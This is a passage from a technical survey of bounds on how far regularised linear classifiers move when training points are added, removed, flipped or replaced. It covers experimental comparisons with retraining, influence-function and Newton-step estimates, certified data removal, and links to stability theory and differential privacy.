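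Stronger regularisation can narrow the intervals yet leave more labels undecided. On kdd2010 at a ratio of 0.01%, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 makes the intervals seven times narrower, but the share of undecided labels rises from 0.0036% to 0.0075%. The scores also shrink, and the decision boundary moves. At λ = 1 the share barely depends on the ratio, which suggests that a few dozen test items lie almost exactly on the new boundary. The same seems to happen on cod-rna, where almost every label is decided at λ = 0.1 but about 35 remain undecided at λ = 1.

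The perfect results for ijcnn and for a9a at λ = 1 should be interpreted with some caution. Negative examples heavily outnumber positive ones in both data sets, and a strongly regularised classifier may assign nearly every item to the larger class. In that case, small changes in the training data cannot flip a label, but the classifier is not very useful. A high share of decided labels shows only that predictions are stable under the alteration, and they may still be inaccurate.

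Smaller training sets leave more labels undecided at the same ratio. When Okumura and colleagues cut the old training set from all of a9a to a tenth of it, the share of undecided labels at a ratio of 1% and λ = 0.01 rose from 3.5% to 7.4%. On kdd2010 the share rose from 0.13% to 0.52%.

Zhou and colleagues tested larger changes. At a ratio of 10%, the ball bound left 25.7%, 17.7% and 14.0% of labels undecided for logistic regression at three increasing strengths of regularisation. For the L2-SVM it left 4.88%, 5.10% and 5.25% undecided, so stronger regularisation did not help. This may be because the squared hinge gradient of a correctly classified point grows faster than the logistic gradient as the coefficients shrink. When the point's margin falls from 0.5 to 0, the squared hinge gradient doubles in length, while the logistic gradient grows by only about a third. The longer g can then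 cancel the benefit of a larger λ. But if the near-linear growth of the logistic widths comes from an error in the code, the logistic percentages are affected as well.

The gap bound of 2016 also determined over 99.9% of labels on the largest data set, kdd-a, which has the same 8.4 million points as kdd2010. Hanada and colleagues trained SVMs with a smoothed hinge loss on 80% of each of five data sets and kept the rest for testing. They replaced every nonzero value in up to 100 randomly chosen rows with a random value from the feature's range, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. The bounds determined fewer labels on url, which has 2.4 million points, when 100 rows changed, and fewer still on the three smaller data sets.

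Much of this difference probably comes from dataset size. If each replaced row counts as a removal and an addition, replacing 100 rows gives a ratio of 0.003% on kdd-a but 1.25% on news20, which has about 20,000 documents. These alterations are also harsher than random additions and removals, because random values can produce points unlike any in the data. The experiment also used the looser score limits that follow from the separate coefficient limits, so the results understate what the gap bound can do. Partial optimisation helped considerably where the original bound was poor, but made almost no difference on kdd-a, where hardly any labels remained to be decided.

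In 2023, Hanada and colleagues added or removed one to ten points in four data sets of between 20,000 and five million points. The share of decided labels fell with every increase in the number of changes and with weaker regularisation. On the document collections rcv1 and news20, the limits derived from the dual variables decided more labels than the gap ball for larger λ, but fewer for smaller λ. With ordinary word counts, the dual limits should rarely decide more labels than the gap ball on whole documents, but this experiment scaled every feature to a mean square of 1, which gives rare words very large values. A single rare word can then dominate a document's vector, so the sum of absolute feature values, on which the dual limits depend, is not much larger than the vector's length.

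### Time compared with retraining

Okumura and colleagues compared the time for computing the coefficient intervals with the time for retraining by a solver that starts from the old coefficients. Both ran on a single core of a 3.5 GHz workstation. For λ = 0.01, the times at ratios of 0.01% and 1% were:

| Data set | Retraining | Ball bound | Retraining time divided by bound time |
|---|---|---|---|
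| a9a | 46 to 62 ms | 0.0045 to 0.195 ms | 10,000 to 320 |
| ijcnn | 84 to 100 ms | 0.0064 to 0.284 ms | 13,000 to 350 |
| cod-rna | 130 to 190 ms | 0.0065 to 0.238 ms | 20,000 to 800 |
| kdd2010 | 85 to 178 s | 0.15 to 0.36 s | 560 to 500 |

On the smaller data sets, the advantage shrinks quickly as the ratio rises, because only the bound's computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of altered points. On kdd2010, the bound takes about 0.15 seconds even for the smallest change. Most of this time is probably spent handling vectors with 20 million entries, a task that does not depend on how many points are altered.

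Stronger regularisation makes retraining faster, which reduces the bound's speed advantage. At λ = 1, retraining on kdd2010 takes only 26 to 38 seconds, 109 to 162 times as long as computing the bound. On the other three data sets at a ratio of 1%, retraining takes 78 to 136 times as long.

The speed advantage shrinks further when many items must be labelled. The bound for cod-rna's coefficients takes a few microseconds at the lowest ratio, but computing limits for all 271,617 test items takes about five milliseconds. At λ = 1, the reported time for retraining is only 11 to 14 times as long. The comparison also counts undecided labels as finished, but anyone who needs every label must still retrain at least partially if even one is undecided.

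Computing the bounds instead of retraining saves the most time when the data set is very large or changes very often. Retraining on a9a takes about a twentieth of a second, and few people would accept an interval instead of an exact answer to save that time once. Over 10,000 successive changes, retraining would take around eight minutes in total, while computing the bound for single points would take well under a second.

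Computing the gap bound also took much less time than retraining from the old solution in the 2016 experiments. The table shows the lowest and highest share of the retraining time that this took across all five data sets and four values of λ.

| What changed | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Single entries (1 and 10,000) | 0.000005% to 0.005% | 0.005% to 2% |
| Whole rows (1 and 100) | 0.00003% to 0.08% | 0.2% to 6% |
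| Whole features (1 and 100) | 0.000009% to 0.02% | 0.001% to 0.8% |

The measured times do not always follow the operation counts. On kdd-a with λ = 0.001, going from one altered row to 100 raises the time to compute the bound from 0.00005% to 1% of the retraining time, a factor of 20,000, although the number of altered entries should rise only about a hundredfold. Memory access or other details of the program presumably account for the rest of the increase. The operation counts are therefore a poor guide to the exact speed-up, but even a bound that takes 6% of the retraining time saves substantial time.

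### Leave-one-out validation

Leave-one-out validation benefits from the bounds in a way that is easy to measure, because the final error count is exact. Okumura and colleagues used leave-one-out validation to choose among 21 values of λ, from 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) to 1. The following times, in seconds, are for logistic regression and cover all 21 values:

| Data set | Points | Features | Retraining for every point | Ball bound, then full retraining | Ball bound, then early stopping |
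|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sonar | 208 | 60 | 14.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| splice | 1,000 | 60 | 58.2 | 28.6 | 13.3 |
| w5a | 9,888 | 300 | 4,076 | 727 | 346 |
| a7a | 16,100 | 123 | 25,197 | 10,564 | 1,219 |

On a7a, the total computing time falls from seven hours to twenty minutes. The ball bound at w_old contributes a factor of only 2.4, and the rest comes from stopping each retraining once the sign is certain. This is partly because very small values of λ make the initial interval so wide that many points remain undecided, but a few steps of retraining are often enough to decide them.

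Two further tricks save more time. One drops values of λ whose error limits already rule them out, and the other processes the points with the smallest old margins first, since these are the most likely to be errors. On a7a, the tricks alone cut ordinary retraining from seven hours to 12,027 seconds, about half, and adding the bound and early stopping cuts it to 187 seconds. A factor of 64 is therefore a fair estimate of what the bound and early stopping add, since the overall factor of 135 includes the saving from the tricks.

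For the L2-SVM, Okumura and colleagues also compared the ball bound with two older methods. One skips retraining when the removed point is not a support vector, since removing it should leave the solution unchanged. The other, the ξ-α estimator, computes a different lower limit on the removed point's score. On a7a, these methods took 14,303 and 12,177 seconds, compared with 8,506 for the ball bound with full retraining and 2,089 with early stopping. The ball bound was also faster than both on the other three data sets.

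The results were less clear when the original features were replaced with 100 Gaussian features, each measuring how close an item is to one of 100 randomly chosen training points. Without the two tricks, the ball bound with full retraining was slower than the ξ-α estimator on three of the four data sets, taking 58,481 seconds on w5a compared with 46,427. With early stopping, the ball bound was faster on all four, but only by 0.3% on w5a, and the ξ-α estimator did not use early stopping in this comparison. The claim that the ball bound is tighter than existing leave-one-out bounds is therefore well supported for the original features but not for the Gaussian ones. If the program had the same sign error as the printed leave-one-out formulas, correcting it might improve the results.

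In the 2023 experiments, Hanada and colleagues varied λ from 1 to 2⁻¹⁰ and found that it had surprisingly little effect on the number of retrainings:

| Data set | Points | Features | Retrainings, λ = 1 | Retrainings, λ = 2⁻¹⁰ | Time relative to ordinary leave-one-out, λ = 1 | Same, λ = 2⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arcene | 200 | 9,961 | 86 | 97 | 35% | 36% |
| dexter | 600 | 11,035 | 42 | 43 | 7% | 7% |
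| gisette | 6,000 | 4,955 | 176 | 345 | 4% | 14% |

Arcene and dexter have far more features than points, so a linear classifier can almost certainly separate the classes. As λ falls, the coefficients grow and the loss gradients shrink, so the intervals stay about as wide relative to the scores. If only the factor 1/λ mattered, making regularisation a thousand times weaker would leave almost every label undecided. Results from such data sets provide little evidence of how the bound performs with weak regularisation on data that are not separable.

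On gisette, the share of time is larger than the share of retrainings. At λ = 2⁻¹⁰, the method retrains for 5.7% of the points but takes 14% of the time needed to retrain for all of them. The bound tends to make retraining unnecessary for the points whose removal changes the classifier least. Retraining from the old coefficients would have been quick for those points anyway, so the remaining retrainings are the slow ones. On arcene, the share of time is smaller than the share of retrainings because stopping early saves more time than this selection effect adds. Computing the bounds for all 6,000 points of gisette takes less than a second.

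On gisette too, exact retraining with bounds was faster than the approximate Newton step. With λ = 1, preparing the Newton matrix took over four hours, while the exact method took under 13 minutes in total. The Newton step could be faster on data with fewer features, since its preparation time grows with the cube of the number of features.

### Eliminating features

The gains were much less predictable when Hanada and colleagues used the bound for removed features to speed up stepwise feature elimination. They timed only the first elimination. In 17 of 33 combinations of data set and λ, fewer than half of the candidate features needed retraining. The best case was dexter with λ = 1/2, where only 4.8% needed it. On the same data set with λ = 2⁻⁹, 92.5% needed it, and the method saved less than 1% of the time.

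Tighter bounds do not guarantee a larger saving here, because the point at which the search stops also depends on the best actual error count. On arcene, whose validation set has only 20 items, lowering λ from 2⁻⁴ to 2⁻⁵ reduced the best count from six errors to five. The lower limits hardly changed, but because the best count was one error lower, many more of them reached it, and the share of features that needed retraining fell from 74.5% to 7.6%.

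## Influence estimates and certified data removal

The ball bound is wide because it must hold for every curvature of at least λ. Measuring the curvature at w_old instead gives a single estimate of w_new, but without a guarantee. The best of these estimates are far closer to w_new than one would expect from the width of the ball. With a bound on the remaining error and some added noise, they can also be used to delete records from a trained classifier.

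### Two estimates from the same gradient

Both standard estimates use the Hessian, the matrix of an objective's second derivatives, which describes its curvature in every direction. Let H_old and H_new be the Hessians of the old and the new objective, both taken at w_old. For logistic regression,

H_new = λI + (1/n_new) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that point i is positive and the sum runs over the new training set. The two estimates of w_new are

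- Newton step: w_old − H_new⁻¹g;
- influence function: w_old − (n_new/n_old)·H_old⁻¹g.

The influence function estimates how far the solution moves by finding the rate at which it moves when the weight of the altered points changes very slightly, then extrapolating that rate to the whole alteration. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it from classical statistics into mainstream machine learning. Their formula is for one removed point and includes the penalty in each loss. Rewriting it in terms of g produces the factor n_new/n_old.

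After a removal, H_old still includes the curvature of the deleted points, so the influence function estimates the change in the coefficients as if those points still limited it. But the same inverse of H_old can be used for every alteration, while the Newton step needs a new inverse each time. The estimated effects of separate points can also be added together.

Forming a Hessian takes on the order of n·d² operations, and inverting it takes on the order of d³. Koh and Liang avoid both steps by solving for H_old⁻¹g iteratively, using only Hessian-vector products. They also estimate these products from randomly sampled points, which gave accurate results on 55,000 training images with ten runs of 5,000 samples each.

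### Where the estimates fall in the ball

The Newton step always lands inside the ball. Write s = H_new⁻¹g for the step. Since the curvature is at least λ in every direction,

gᵀs = sᵀH_new s ≥ λ‖s‖²,

which is the inequality that defines the ball. Exact retraining obeys the same formula as the Newton step, except that it uses the average Hessian between w_old and w_new in place of the Hessian at w_old. The ball covers every Hessian the data might produce, and the estimate picks one.

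In the two-point example with λ = 1, removing x = 0.1 gives g = −0.358. The new objective has curvature 3, so the Newton step goes to 0.547 + 0.358/3 = 0.667. This is exactly w_new, because the objective is quadratic along this stretch. The old objective has curvature 2.01, so the influence function gives 0.547 + ½ × 0.358/2.01 = 0.636, about three quarters of the true change. With the logistic loss, the Newton step is no longer exact but still very close:

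| | Squared hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Old coefficient | 0.547 | 0.244 |
| Ball bound | 0.547 to 0.905 | 0.244 to 0.439 |
| Influence function | 0.636 | 0.331 |
| Newton step | 0.6667 | 0.4007 |
| Retrained coefficient | 0.6667 | 0.4011 |

For an L2-SVM in general, the Newton step is exact if the same training points have margins below 1 before and after the step.

The influence function's estimate also stays inside the ball when points are only removed, but it can leave the ball when points are added. For example, if the training set holds only x = 0.1 and we add x = 1, with the squared hinge loss and λ = 1, the estimate is 1.580. The ball's upper end is 0.902, and retraining gives 0.547. An estimate outside the ball must be wrong, and moving it to the nearest point of the ball always brings it closer to the retrained coefficients w_new.

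### How accurate the estimates are

Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with actual retraining for logistic regression on handwritten digits. They removed only one of the 55,000 training images at a time, testing the 500 with the largest estimated effect on one test image. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

The same method failed for an SVM with the plain hinge loss, greatly overestimating the changes. This happened because the hinge loss is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, and the Hessian is just λI. The Newton step then goes to w_old − g/λ, the point in the ball farthest from w_old, and for a single removal the influence function goes almost as far. When Koh and Liang used a smooth approximation of the hinge for the estimate only, the correlation between predicted and actual changes rose to 0.95.

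Influence estimates can correlate perfectly with the actual effects and still be the wrong size, for example when every estimate is half the true value. Koh, Ang and colleagues found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) that estimates for whole groups of points correlated well with the actual effects even where the errors were large. They also showed that this correlation need not hold in general. A high correlation is enough for some purposes, such as choosing which labels to check first. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam data set and found that checking points in order of estimated influence repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss. But deciding whether a classifier's coefficients have moved beyond a tolerance requires knowing the size of the change.

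In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points from five image, text and audio data sets and retrained a logistic regression each time. The influence function typically underestimated the effect of the removal, while the Newton step was accurate. On a data set of cat and dog images, the influence function also ranked the removed groups in the wrong order.

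The size of the underestimate depends on a point's leverage,

hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)·xᵢᵀK⁻¹xᵢ,

where K is the Hessian of the summed losses plus the penalty. This is the share of the curvature along the point's own direction of influence that the point itself supplies. If the total penalty stays fixed, as in LIBLINEAR with a fixed C, the Newton step for removing point i alone is the influence estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ. The leverages add up to at most d, so their average is at most d/n. For the 40,000 film reviews in the paper, with 512 features, that is 1.3%, and the correction hardly matters. For the 1,600 audio clips, also with 512 features, it is up to 32%, and at that leverage the Newton step is 47% longer. Stronger regularisation lowers the leverages, and in the experiments the influence function became accurate only when λ was large.

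The rescaled influence function of Rubinstein and Hopkins adds up these single-point Newton steps. It keeps the convenience of a sum and came close to the full Newton step in most of their tests, though not in all the audio ones. It still ignores how the removed points interact. Removing many random points also reduces the total curvature of the remaining data, and a later paper by the same two researchers corrects for this by multiplying the sum by n/(n − k), where k is the number of points removed.

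That paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), also proves how fast the errors shrink for logistic regression on normally distributed features. The rates hold when k and d are both much smaller than √n, and they ignore constants and logarithmic factors:

| | Random k points | Worst k points |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the Newton step | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
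| Distance between the two estimates | (k + d)√(kd)/n² | (k² + d√(kd))/n² |

For one random point and 100 features, the influence function estimate is therefore about ten times as far from w_new as the Newton step estimate. When k and d are similar, the two methods have similar rates.

### From an estimate to a guarantee

The bound that certifies an unfinished retraining also certifies an estimate. If the new objective's gradient at the estimated point has length at most a, the retrained coefficients are within a/λ of that point. In the logistic example, the gradient at the Newton point is −0.00044. The ball bound there gives an interval from 0.4007 to 0.4011, more than 400 times narrower than the interval computed at w_old. Measuring that gradient takes a pass through the data.

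The gradient can also be bounded in advance, but the usual bounds are extremely loose. They use λ to limit the length of the step, which is squared, and then divide by λ again to convert the gradient into a distance, so the result is proportional to 1/λ³. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that the λ that predicts best is typically around d/n. At that λ, these bounds are about k²n/d², so they get worse as the data set grows. With a million points (n), 100 features (d) and ten random removals (k), the bound is about 10,000, while the actual error is around a billionth (again ignoring constants and logarithms).

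They remedy this by using the curvature near the estimate instead of λ. If the curvature is at least m everywhere within distance r of the Newton point, and a/m is less than r, then the minimum lies within a/m of the Newton point. This holds because the strong convexity argument uses the curvature only out to distance a/m.

For logistic regression, if no feature vector is longer than 1, the curvature of each loss shrinks by a factor of at most e^r over a distance r. So we can take m = λ + e^(−r)·μ, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average loss Hessian at the centre.

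The same argument works at w_old, where it improves the ball bound. As long as ‖g‖/m is less than r, we can replace λ with m, which shrinks every interval. For example, if λ = 0.001, μ = 0.02, ‖g‖ = 0.0001 and r = 0.1, then m is 0.019, and the maximum distance between old and new coefficients falls from 0.1 to about 0.005. We need to compute μ only once, during the original training, because each removal lowers n·μ by at most 1/4 and additions cannot lower it. However, μ is at most 1/(4d), and it is zero when there are more features than points, so the gain is large only when there are few features and λ is well below 1/(4d).

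### Deleting a record so that nobody can tell

A model close to the one retrained without a deleted record may still reveal that the record was in the training data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear regression in which each feature occurs in only one training point. Retraining without a point makes the coefficient of its feature exactly zero, so even a small nonzero coefficient reveals that the point was in the training data.

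Certified removal requires the updated model to be statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one. Training includes some randomness, so the requirement is stated in terms of probabilities. For any set of possible models, the probability that the removal method produces a model in that set must be within a factor of e^ε of the probability that retraining does. This factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and 2.7 for ε = 1. A relaxed version also allows a small additional probability δ.

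The method adds a random linear term, bᵀw, to the summed training objective. To delete a point, it takes a Newton step using the new Hessian, which the paper also calls an influence function despite the change of Hessian. The step leaves a small gradient u, so the updated coefficients exactly minimise a slightly different objective, with b − u in place of b. If the noise is spread widely enough that b and b − u are almost equally likely, an observer cannot reliably tell the updated model from a retrained one, so the noise must be large compared with the longest possible u. The linear term adds no curvature and cancels in the formula for g, so the ball bound applies unchanged to classifiers trained this way.

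Strong convexity supplies the limit on u. The Newton step for one removed point has length at most 2C/(λ(n − 1)), where C is the longest possible loss gradient, because the summed objective has curvature of at least λ(n − 1). If the loss's second derivative changes at a rate of at most γ, and no feature vector is longer than 1, then

‖u‖ ≤ γ(n − 1)·‖step‖² ≤ 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)).

Guo and colleagues use C = 1 and γ = 1/4 for logistic regression, which limits the gradient left after the Newton step to about 1/(λ²n). Without the step, the limit is 2. The Newton step therefore lowers the worst-case limit only if λ exceeds 1/√(2n), or about 0.007 for 10,000 points. The theorem doesn't cover the L2-SVM, because the second derivative of the squared hinge loss jumps at margin 1.

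A second bound uses the actual data:

‖u‖ ≤ γ·‖X‖·‖step‖·‖X·step‖,

where X is the matrix of remaining feature vectors and ‖X‖ is its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch a vector. This bound uses the length of the step actually taken, which is usually much shorter than λ alone guarantees. In tests on handwritten 3s and 8s, it was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case limit, but still far above the true gradient.

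Two constants account for a little of that gap. The second derivative of the logistic loss changes at a rate of at most 0.0962, not 1/4, and averaging the change in curvature along the step gives another factor of 1/2. Together, these two corrections make both bounds 5.2 times smaller.

Each deletion adds its bound to a running total, and the method retrains from scratch once the total exceeds a budget set by the noise. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the budget is 0.23σ. The data-dependent bound makes the method practical, because the worst-case limit would require too much noise. At λ = 0.01 and 10,000 points, that limit adds about 1 to the total per deletion, so 100 deletions without retraining would require σ of about 440. With 100 features, the noise vector would then be about 4,400 long, while all the loss gradients add up to at most 10,000.

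Guo and colleagues measured these times:

| Task | Deletion | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| Film review sentiment | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| Scene photographs | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| House numbers | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

The classifier trained on a million scene photographs could handle over 10,000 deletions before retraining, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Increasing regularisation or noise allows more deletions but reduces accuracy. Deleting oddly shaped digits made retraining necessary sooner than deleting typical ones, because the odd digits had influenced the classifier more.

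The paper's pseudo-code doubles the penalty in the training objective and omits it from the Hessian, so implementations should follow the equations instead.

### What later work changed

Much of the later work aims to reduce the noise. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari et al., 2021) adds noise after the Newton step instead of during training, in proportion to a bound on the distance between the step's result and w_new. That bound again contains 1/λ³. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* replaces λ with the curvature of the loss on the data that remain after the deletion, and doubling the value used in the formula cuts the noise to one eighth.

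When a dataset has about as many features as points, the number of Newton steps needed depends on how removal is defined. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) reports experiments in which one step needed enough noise to damage the model, while two steps needed far less. These experiments estimated the noise level from a random sample of deletions and scaled it up to approximate the worst one, so they don't carry a strict guarantee. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* that one step is enough under a definition suited to normally distributed noise.

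The shape of the noise probably explains much of the difference. Without the allowance δ, the method of Guo and colleagues uses noise whose typical length grows in proportion to the number of features d, whereas the typical length of normally distributed noise grows with √d. For 10,000 features, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the normally distributed noise is about 23 times shorter.

Deletion requests may also depend on models that the company has already released. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) handles this with bounds that cover every set of deletions up to a fixed size, so the guarantee holds however people choose their requests. After m deletions, its bound on the Newton step's error grows as m²/n², ignoring logarithms, but the bound on the change from one release to the next grows only as m/n². The survey *SoK* (2026) lists other extensions, including removal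 without access to the original data and methods that replace the Newton step with noisy gradient descent.

It is hard to test whether all this noise is necessary. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) derives a lower bound on the true ε from how well a test can distinguish updated models from reference models. For the noisy Newton method on a one-dimensional cubic loss, this bound came much closer to the certified value than it did for neural networks. For the logistic loss the bound was zero, so either the deletions left less trace than the certificate allows or the test was too weak to detect it.

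## From one known change to every change of a given size

The ball bound of Okumura and colleagues covers one known list of altered points. To cover every alteration of k points, we need a number G that the length of g never exceeds for any of them. The retrained coefficients then always lie within G/λ of w_old.

This is the wider ball centred on w_old, because the direction of g is now unknown too. An upper limit on curvature no longer helps, because it does not move the far end of the ball bound, and that end could now lie in any direction.

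### Replacements and label flips in logistic regression

Suppose somebody replaces k of the n training points, and no feature vector, old or new, is longer than R. The number of points stays the same, so g = D/n, where D is the sum of the k added loss gradients minus the sum of the k removed ones. A logistic gradient is never longer than its feature vector, so D has length at most 2kR, and

‖w_new − w_old‖ ≤ 2kR/(λn).

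Flipping a label does at most half as much damage. The old gradient of a point with margin m is −y·x/(1 + e^m), and after the flip it is +y·x/(1 + e^(−m)). The two fractions add up to 1, so each flip changes the sum of the gradients by exactly y·x, whatever the classifier. For k flips,

‖w_new − w_old‖ ≤ kR/(λn).

With 10,000 points, R = 1 and λ = 0.1, each replacement can move the coefficients by at most 0.002 and each flip by at most 0.001. A score xᵀw moves by at most ‖x‖ times as much as the coefficients do.

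For flips, R is the length of the longest feature vector in the data. For replacements, someone has to enforce R by rejecting or rescaling feature vectors longer than R before training. Otherwise, a single new point with huge feature values could make g arbitrarily long.

The replacement bound is tighter if we know the length of w_old. No margin is below −R‖w_old‖, so no gradient is longer than R/(1 + e^(−R‖w_old‖)). With R = 1 and ‖w_old‖ = 1, this lowers the limit for one replacement from 2 to 1.46 (before dividing by λn). As w_old approaches zero, the limit falls to 1, which is the same as the limit for a flip.

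### The L2-SVM

The squared hinge loss has a slope of 2·max(0, 1 − m), which grows without limit as the margin falls. But g uses the gradients at w_old only, and margins there are at least −R‖w_old‖. The slope is therefore at most

2(1 + R‖w_old‖),

and k replacements move the coefficients by at most 4kR(1 + R‖w_old‖)/(λn).

Bounding ‖w_old‖ as well gives a limit that is available before training. With all coefficients at zero, every margin is 0, every loss is 1 and the objective is 1. The minimum of the objective is therefore at most 1, and the penalty at w_old can't exceed that minimum, so (λ/2)‖w_old‖² ≤ 1 and ‖w_old‖ ≤ √(2/λ).

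This bound on ‖w_old‖ can be halved. Multiplying the optimality condition by w_old shows that λ‖w_old‖² equals the average of 2m·max(0, 1 − m) over the training points. That expression is at most 1/2, so ‖w_old‖ ≤ 1/√(2λ). For R = 1 and λ = 0.1, the slope limit is 10.9 with the original bound and 6.5 with the halved one. If the trained classifier has ‖w_old‖ = 1, the limit is 4.

Flipping a label changes the summed gradient of the squared hinge loss by 4‖x‖ if the old margin m is between −1 and 1, and by 2(1 + |m|)‖x‖ otherwise. The limit for flips is therefore at least four times as large as in logistic regression at the same λ.

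### Removing any k points

Removals need no R, because the removed points come from a data set that we have. Recall that a point's contribution is its loss gradient at w_old plus λw_old. Removing k points makes g equal to minus the sum of their contributions, divided by n − k. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

‖w_new − w_old‖ ≤ (sum of the k largest contribution lengths)/(λ(n − k)).

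One pass through the data gives all the lengths. Sorting them and taking running totals then gives the bound for every k, for either loss.

The bound is loose because the longest contributions usually point in different directions and partly cancel. A tighter bound would use the k contributions whose sum is longest. If the direction of that sum were known, we could find them by sorting the points by how far their contributions extend in that direction and taking the top k. But the best direction and the best points depend on each other. Trying every subset is infeasible, since there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten points from 10,000.

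Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, face the same problem. They note that even approximating the longest sum to within a constant factor would refute the small-set expansion hypothesis, an unproven but widely used assumption in complexity theory, so they compute an upper limit instead. The squared length of a sum is the total of all inner products between its members, including each member with itself. For each point, they add up its k largest inner products with all points, itself included, and then add up the k largest of these totals. The square root of the result is the upper limit, and it is never above the sum of the k largest lengths. When the contributions are nearly perpendicular to each other and k is small, the limit is about √k times their typical length instead of k times.

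This refinement requires the inner products of all pairs of points, which take up 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 points and eight terabytes for a million.

### How many alterations a prediction survives

A limit on the score turns directly into a count. If an item x has score s, its label is safe from k replacements in logistic regression as long as 2kR‖x‖/(λn) is less than |s|, that is, as long as

k < λn|s|/(2R‖x‖).

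For label flips, the bound loses its factor of 2. Suppose there are 10,000 training points, feature vectors have length at most 1, and λ = 0.1. Then the predicted label of an item with length 1 and a score of 0.4 does not change under any 199 replacements (about 2% of the data) or any 399 flips (about 4%).

If we also know that ‖w_old‖ = 1, we can use the sharper limits. The table compares logistic regression with an L2-SVM whose coefficients also have length 1 and which gives the item the same score:

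| Alteration | Logistic regression | L2-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 273 | 49 |
| Label flip | 399 | 99 |
| Removal | 459 | 96 |

The removal counts are calculated as if every contribution had the maximum length that R and ‖w_old‖ allow. Using the sorted lengths from real data instead would usually give higher counts.

These counts grow in proportion to n, so the certified share of the data is the same for large and small data sets with the same λ and score. But when the alterations are random, the ball bound widens only with √k, so the certified share increases as the data set grows.

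λ strongly affects how far the count falls below the true count. In the earlier logistic regression example, the single feature equals 1 for all 100 training points, 75 of which are positive. The most damaging flips turn positive labels negative. After 24 of these flips, positive points still outnumber negative ones, but the 25th makes the classes equal in size and the coefficient zero. The true count is therefore 24 for every λ.

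| λ | Old coefficient | Certified flips | Flips the label really survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 1 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 | 24 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 | 0.0244 | 24 | 24 |

All the harmful flips push in the same direction here, so none of them cancel, and the whole shortfall comes from using the curvature λ in place of the true curvature. Stronger regularisation does not reduce accuracy in this example, but it can on real data, and the higher count then applies to a less accurate classifier.

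Removals have a second source of slack, because removing the points with the longest contributions may move the score away from a label change. With λ = 1, the negative points in this example have contributions of length 0.75 and the positive ones 0.25. Summing the largest lengths therefore assumes that the negative points are removed first, although removing them would only make the score more positive. This gives a count of 21, but the label survives any 49 removals.

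We can correct this by applying the ball bound to the item itself. For a known change, the ball lets a positive score fall by at most (xᵀg + ‖x‖·‖g‖)/(2λ). Let vᵢ be what altering point i adds to n_new·g, which is yᵢxᵢ for a logistic flip and minus the contribution for a removal. Then no k alterations can lower the score by more than the sum of the k largest values of

(xᵀvᵢ + ‖x‖·‖vᵢ‖)/2,

divided by λn_new. An alteration that pushes the score straight down counts in full, one that acts at right angles to the item counts half, and one that pushes the score straight up counts nothing. In the example, this raises the certified number of removals from 21 to 44. It takes a pass through the training data for each item, which is reasonable for a disputed loan decision but slow for a million test items.

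### Stability theory and private learning

The bound for a single alteration is much older than the ball bound. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, studied how well a classifier's training error predicts its error on new data. They call a learning algorithm uniformly stable with constant β if removing any one point from any training set changes the loss on every item by at most β.

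For L2 regularisation and a loss with slope at most 1, they prove that removing one point moves the coefficients by at most R/(λn). Their formula has 2λm in the denominator because they write the penalty as λ‖w‖², without the factor ½, and call the number of points m. They also keep dividing the losses by m after the removal, so the term λw_old never appears. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so it moves the coefficients by at most 2R/(λn), the same limit as above with k = 1. Their proof doesn't need a differentiable loss, so the replacement bound also holds for the ordinary SVM with the plain hinge loss. For losses with unbounded slope, they first bound the length of the coefficient vector by comparing the objective with its value at zero, as we did for the squared hinge.

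Stability gives only a weak guarantee about new data. For an SVM with 10,000 training points, R = 1 and λ = 0.1, Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 0.50 above the average training loss (with each point's loss capped at 1). Random guessing has an error rate of 0.5 on balanced classes. With a million points, the bound on the gap between true error and training loss falls to 0.05. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that the result is useful only if λ is well above 1/√n.

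Private learning uses the same inequality to decide how much noise to add. Differential privacy requires that replacing one person's record change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009) prove that the sensitivity of training, the furthest that one such replacement can move the coefficients, is at most 2/(λn) when feature vectors have length at most 1 and the loss has slope at most 1. Their first method trains the classifier as usual and then adds random noise to the coefficients in proportion to this bound.

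The noise is much larger than the shift it has to hide. With 10,000 points, λ = 0.1, ε = 1 and 100 features, one replacement moves the coefficients by at most 0.002, while the noise vector has an average length of 0.2. In general, the ratio of the average noise length to the bound on the shift is the number of features divided by ε. The second method of Chaudhuri and colleagues adds a random linear term to the training objective instead, and in their experiments it generally gave more accurate classifiers at the same level of privacy. Guo and colleagues later used the same technique for certified removal.

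### Label flips when the training method is unknown

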